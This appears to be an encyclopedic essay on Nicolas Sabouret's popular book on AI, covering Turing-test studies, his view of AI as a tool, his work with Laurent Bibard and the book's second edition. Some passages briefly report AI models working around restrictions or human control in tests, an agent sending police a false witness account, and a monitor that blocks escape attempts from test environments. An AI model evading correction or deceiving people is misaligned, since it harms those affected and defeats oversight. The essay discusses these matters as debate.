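In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing whether people could tell a machine from a human being, instead of asking whether machines think. Sabouret introduces the idea through a party game. A man and a woman go into separate rooms, and the guests send them written questions. Both try to convince the guests that they are the woman. In the Turing test, a computer is in one room and a person in the other, and a judge types messages to each. All the answers arrive after the same delay, so the judge cannot identify the computer by its speed.

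Sabouret then discusses the Loebner Prize. In 1990, Hugh Loebner promised $100,000 and a solid gold medal to the first programmer whose chatbot could pass as human. Sabouret says the contest's expert judges can unmask a chatbot in fewer than five questions. He kept this remark in the November 2025 edition, although the contest had ended before ChatGPT appeared.

Eight months before that edition appeared, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported a new experiment. The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each judge messaged a person and a program at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was human. The programs delayed their messages by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing.

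Three of the programs were large language models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1 from Meta. The fourth was ELIZA. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had instructions to play a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much. In the others, the language models had only some background information and a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. The percentages show how often judges picked the program as the human, over 1,023 games.

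| Program | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a part | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, playing a part | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, short instruction | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short instruction | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short instruction | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A judge guessing at random would take the program for the human half the time. When GPT-4.5 played the part, judges in both groups chose it significantly more often than that, and so more often than the real person. ELIZA's low score shows that they were not simply guessing.

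Jones and Bergen did not specifically recruit experts, so Sabouret's remark about the Loebner judges could still hold for some people. But their results give it little support, since judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at spotting them. Some tactics did help, such as saying something bizarre or ordering the program to ignore its instructions, but most judges made small talk and few used these tactics.

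The programs needed the role of a teenager to pass, so Sabouret could credit their success to whoever wrote that role. Jones and Bergen consider this "a distinction without a difference", because ELIZA's occasional successes also came from its programmer, and a company could train a model to behave that way all the time. They agree with Sabouret that the test measures how human a program seems, which is not the same as intelligence. Judges who decided a witness was human because it lacked knowledge tended to be right, and a program that instantly multiplied 26,534 by 347 would have revealed that it was a machine.

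### A tool and its misuse

In the introduction to the second edition, Sabouret writes that AI has no secret plan to enslave humanity. He treats it as a tool, like a car that can outrun Usain Bolt. In 2021 he made a similar comparison for Université Paris-Saclay, between a Renault 4 and the American sprinter Carl Lewis, and added that machines work "thanks to humans and for humans".

In the 2023 interview, he explained what he means by misuse with an example from medicine. A program that makes decisions from medical images could give a doctor a recommendation to help with a diagnosis. The same program could trigger an operation automatically, even without the patient's consent. The second use is wrong because people have taken the doctor and the patient out of the decision. He compares AI to nuclear physics, where governments should regulate misuse but not the science.

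Some AI methods, especially deep learning, consume a great deal of energy and natural resources. Sabouret also fears that excessive use of them could damage the balance of the ecosystem in the short term, even if no individual user intends harm.

People who worry about losing control of AI make a similar point about the programs themselves. Developers train a program to reach goals, and a program that is switched off or corrected may not reach them. A capable enough program could therefore work around human control as it would any other obstacle, without hating people or having a secret plan. Some AI researchers put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. These are personal estimates, and there is no record of past cases from which to calculate better ones.

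Sabouret would probably answer that a program has no wishes, that people choose its goals and what it may connect to, and that the 2026 incidents began with human mistakes and did little damage. Anthropic's search of about 481 million records of its models' activity gives some support to this view, since it found no cases as serious as the four the company already knew of.

The other side would say that the car is a poor comparison because a driver steers it all the way, while a program that works for days on its own is given a destination and finds the route itself. People will keep making mistakes, and a more capable program could do more damage with each one. They could also point out that nobody in Philadelphia misused anything. The testers wanted examples of ordinary tasks on web pages, but the police received a false witness account.

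They are right on that narrower point. Sabouret uses "misuse" to mean something a person does with a tool, which leaves out harmful actions that no person chose. Those actions still fall far short of extinction, and the claim that they could lead to it rests on a forecast about programs that do not exist yet. In the meantime, both sides could accept the precaution that Sabouret's medical example suggests, keeping a person involved in the decision. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic version of this precaution for its tests. When a monitoring program detects an attempt to break out of the test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

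## Translation, talks and the second edition, 2020 to 2026

### Readers of the first edition

The English edition came out in December 2020, two years before ChatGPT. CRC Press aimed it at readers who had heard predictions of "a possible apocalypse or Eden on earth" but did not know how AI worked. Five years later, CentraleSupélec, an engineering school where Sabouret teaches, still recommended it to English speakers. The book explains how a program plays Go, but the school warns in the notes to its *Academic Writing Center Podcast Episode 1* that it does not cover generative AI.

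In France, the 2019 book brought Sabouret invitations to speak at conferences and public events, according to a 2021 portrait by Université Paris-Saclay. He already had some practice with such audiences from early in his career, when he persuaded his computer science department to take part in the Fête de la science, the national science festival, hoping to interest young people in the subject. The portrait doesn't include the names of the events that followed the book, and the university has an interest in showing that its professors are in demand. But Sabouret has since described one of the invitations himself, and it led to his next book.

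There seems to be no press review of the first edition. The best evidence from schools is *Corpus d'ouvrages niveau collège*, a list of nine books, including Sabouret's, that the Académie de Normandie, the region's state education authority, suggests for technology classes. The list is for collège pupils, aged about 11 to 15, rather than for lycée computing courses. It prices Sabouret's book at €14.

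Three of the other books on AI are comics. Three more titles are about girls and stereotypes, including a careers guide for little girls who don't want to end up as princesses. Whoever drew up the list apparently wanted to attract pupils who might think technology was not for them, and Sabouret's short course with funny drawings suits that purpose. Its inclusion shows that somebody in the authority thought it suitable for this age group, but not how many schools bought it or how far pupils read.

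### A philosopher at ESSEC

ESSEC, a business school near Paris, invited Sabouret to a popular science event because of the 2019 book. Another speaker was Laurent Bibard, a philosopher who teaches management at ESSEC and works on leadership, ethics and complexity. Bibard spoke about what characterizes human beings and what people project onto machines. In the interview with Mermet, Sabouret recalls that Bibard explained in simple terms some ideas that Sabouret had trouble putting into words when people confused human intelligence with AI.

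This was a frank admission from Sabouret, who had just written a book to clear up that confusion. He could explain what the programs did, but the comparison also requires an account of human intelligence. In chapter 2 of the second edition, he still admits that people find it easier to recognize stupidity than to define intelligence precisely.

Sabouret and Bibard began meeting for coffee every month or two and spoke together at several conferences. Eventually Bibard asked why they weren't recording their conversations. They meant to publish a dialogue, but their editors advised against it, so *L'intelligence artificielle n'est pas une question technologique* ("artificial intelligence is not a technological question", 2023) presents their ideas as a single argument.

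Sabouret and Bibard had to discuss the term "artificial intelligence" at some length. Bibard did not want to use it, and Sabouret thinks he changed Bibard's mind by explaining its history and what it meant in that context. Sabouret was defending the name that Luc Julia had attacked in 2019. Bibard accepted the term for the book, but he still tells his lecture audiences that there is no artificial intelligence in the strong sense, only calculation, which he finds extraordinary enough in itself.

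ESSEC Metalab's *Webinar* (2023), the announcement of an online discussion with both authors, presents the book's thesis that the problem lies in what we expect from something we made ourselves, not in artificial intelligence itself. Sabouret contributes knowledge of what the machine does and doesn't do. Bibard takes a deliberately naive view of the technology and asks what sense it makes to use it as we do in private life, business and politics.

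Bibard and Sabouret each told Mermet what he had learned from the other. Bibard chose Sabouret's remark that there are more possible games of chess than atoms in the visible universe, which he likes because it shows that AI works by approximation and is not perfect or exhaustive. That is true, but people cannot list all the games either, and they approximate less well than AI does.

Sabouret chose Bibard's idea that some catastrophes are unavoidable, but humans can recover because they are fallible. He calls this contrast between weakness and adaptability crucial to understanding how people differ from AI. Bibard extends the contrast to animals. He says they are so well suited to one environment that they disappear when someone destroys it, whereas humans are fragile and have had to adapt to almost anything.

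The contrast fits AlphaGo, which would be useless if the rules of Go changed, better than it fits the models of 2026. In tests, Anthropic's Claude often worked around restrictions, which is a kind of adaptation, though an unwanted one.

### Mermet's review of the joint book

Mermet, a computer scientist at the university in Le Havre, reviewed the joint book in November 2024 in *1024*, the bulletin of the Société informatique de France (the French computing society). The 2019 book comes up only when Sabouret explains how he met Bibard, and Mermet gives no opinion of it.

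He begins with 2022, when the public got access to Midjourney, an image generator, and then to ChatGPT. He complains that since then everyone claims to be an expert, and television programs often treat generative AI as if it were all of AI. He welcomes the joint book because it discusses the effects of AI on society with some knowledge of the science. The 2019 book would also help viewers of those programs, because its chapters on route-finding and ants cover other kinds of AI.

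Mermet reports that Bibard and Sabouret first ask why so many people dislike computer systems. They blame companies that save money by replacing advisers with software that can only answer standard questions. The example is good, but it does not fit the thesis about expectations very well. A customer with an unusual problem only wants an answer and isn't dreaming of intelligent machines. The company chose the cheaper system, and the customer has to live with it. Saying that the problem lies in what "we" expect treats the company and the customer as if they were in the same position. Richert similarly objected that Julia had left out economic interests.

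The authors conclude that it is a mistake to take every human out of a decision, because a person can solve unforeseen problems and stop stupid or dangerous decisions. They illustrate this with a controversy between the American sociologist Charles Perrow and the American organizational psychologist Karl Weick. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to react. Weick studied how crews and teams prevent disasters by watching for small failures and improvising.

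Weick's work supports keeping people involved, but Perrow warned that there are limits to what they can do. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, one of Perrow's main cases, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made the accident worse. A person is a useful safeguard only if they have the time and information to understand what the machine is doing.

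Bibard and Sabouret also base the limits of AI on mathematical results about problems that take too long to solve and problems that no program can solve. Mermet finds their examples concrete and vivid. The mathematical results apply to every possible program, so they are more durable than a list of current AI's weaknesses. But they do not show that humans can do better. For example, no known person can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

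The authors also argue that it makes no sense to hold an AI responsible for anything. Sabouret insists in the interview that they wrote about the ethics and responsibility of humans, not of machines. They propose education about AI at every level, including throughout school, because people who don't know how these tools work may misuse them in risky ways.

Mermet says that an open-minded computer scientist will learn little that is really new from the book, which was not written for that purpose. He recommends it for helping specialists explain AI to others and for making readers question what they take for granted, such as the place of emotion in decisions. The review is friendly, and Mermet mentions that Sabouret is a colleague from his research community. He saves his challenges for the interview, where he raises the argument about simulating a brain and asks why the authors compare AI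 with humans but never with animals. Sabouret answers that he sees a continuity between the two, and that animal intelligence is even harder to define.

The joint book also led to more public events. Two ESSEC research chairs invited both men to speak in January 2024, according to ESSEC Metalab's *Conference* (2024). FMSH, a French foundation for the social sciences, announced a debate with them for that October in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) and organized it with the Calouste Gulbenkian Foundation. The announcements mostly repeat the publisher's summary and don't report what the audiences thought. Éditions de l'Aube also reissued the book in a smaller format in 2024.

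### The second edition

Sabouret returned to the book in 2025. In the introduction, which Ellipses includes in a free extract, he writes that fascination with AI has only grown since 2019 and that every week brings more "annonces tonitruantes" (thunderous announcements). He therefore finds it as urgent as ever to "apaiser le débat" (calm the debate). He also hopes to share his wonder at an extraordinary tool and explain its limits.

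He compares reactions to ChatGPT with reactions to the first looms, which he places in the Renaissance. He says some people called looms the devil's machine, while others imagined that clothes would make themselves and nobody would need to work. The truth turned out to be somewhere in between. Similarly, some people expect ChatGPT to end the work of writing, and others treat it as the answer to all their problems.

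The comparison is less reassuring than he intends. In the early nineteenth century, power looms made cloth much cheaper and ruined a great many handloom weavers. The result for society as a whole was indeed somewhere in between, but a weaver who had lost his living would have had reason to side with the pessimists. The joint book has the same weakness. Mermet reports that it presents AI as another in a long line of tools that lighten or remove tedious work, a view that leaves out the people who were paid to do that work.

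The new edition has two chapters on generative AI, according to CentraleSupélec, and is 44 pages longer than the first. Sabouret seems to have changed the opening chapters much less. Chapter 1 starts with the same sum as the English edition, and its main example of machine learning is AlphaGo, not ChatGPT.

The passage on chatbots in chapter 2 looks the most dated. Sabouret says that these programs can respond to more or less anything, from the riddle about Henri IV's white horse to "T'as de beaux yeux, tu sais ?" ("you have beautiful eyes, you know"), a famous line from a 1938 French film, but that they do so "en anglais, le plus souvent" (mostly in English). He encourages readers to look for one online or in a phone app, again warning that it will probably be in English. He promises that they will very soon get it to talk nonsense, though some of its answers may pleasantly surprise them.

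He almost certainly wrote this for the first edition, since he says in the new introduction that ChatGPT can use every language. A teenager who follows his advice in 2026 will probably ask a question in French and get a fluent answer in French.

Sabouret's prediction that chatbots will produce nonsense holds up better than his remark about English. Chatbots still make things up, and a determined user can still lead one astray, though this usually takes more skill than it did with ELIZA. Sabouret could have fixed the passage by putting it in the past tense and referring readers to the new chapters, which would have shown how much chatbots had improved in six years. Instead, readers can disprove one of the limits he describes on their phones, and they may then doubt others that still hold.

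### The podcast and the Puteaux talk

CentraleSupélec's writing center released its podcast with Sabouret on 21 November 2025, three days after the new edition appeared, according to the episode list in CentraleSupélec's *AWC Podcast Episode 6*. He was the first guest in a series about communicating research and how writing and learning are changing. He and the hosts, Michelle Awad and Melissa Thomas, discussed his books, the effect of AI on learning, and its role in research and scientific publishing. He also mentioned using AI to decipher babies' cries, and the episode notes link to a study that found cries carry information about a baby's age and identity.

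Sabouret told CentraleSupélec that people always worry about how the young will cope with AI tools, but that "they adapt very well". He thinks older people are the ones who have difficulty changing their habits. He expects that adults will tell young people how to use the tools, and that young people will then find new ways to use them.

He may be right about habits, but people can adapt to a tool without understanding it. A student can get a good essay out of a chatbot without knowing that it sometimes invents the books it cites. If young people learned such things through use alone, they would not need Sabouret's book. In a later episode of the same series, the neuroscience researcher Ervan Achirou raises a different worry. He says that struggling with a problem is itself a way to learn, because the effort strengthens connections in the brain. On that view, a student who adapts very well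 to AI could learn less, because they would struggle less with problems themselves.

The podcast notes also advertised a signing of the new edition on 5 December at a bookshop in Palaiseau, south of Paris. Sabouret was due to speak on 21 February 2026 at the Palais de la Médiathèque in Puteaux, just west of Paris, as part of the thirtieth "La Science se Livre" festival. Outgoing's *Conférence : Comprendre l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an events listing, describes a beginners' talk on how AI works, with the same title as the 2019 book, audience questions and another signing afterward.
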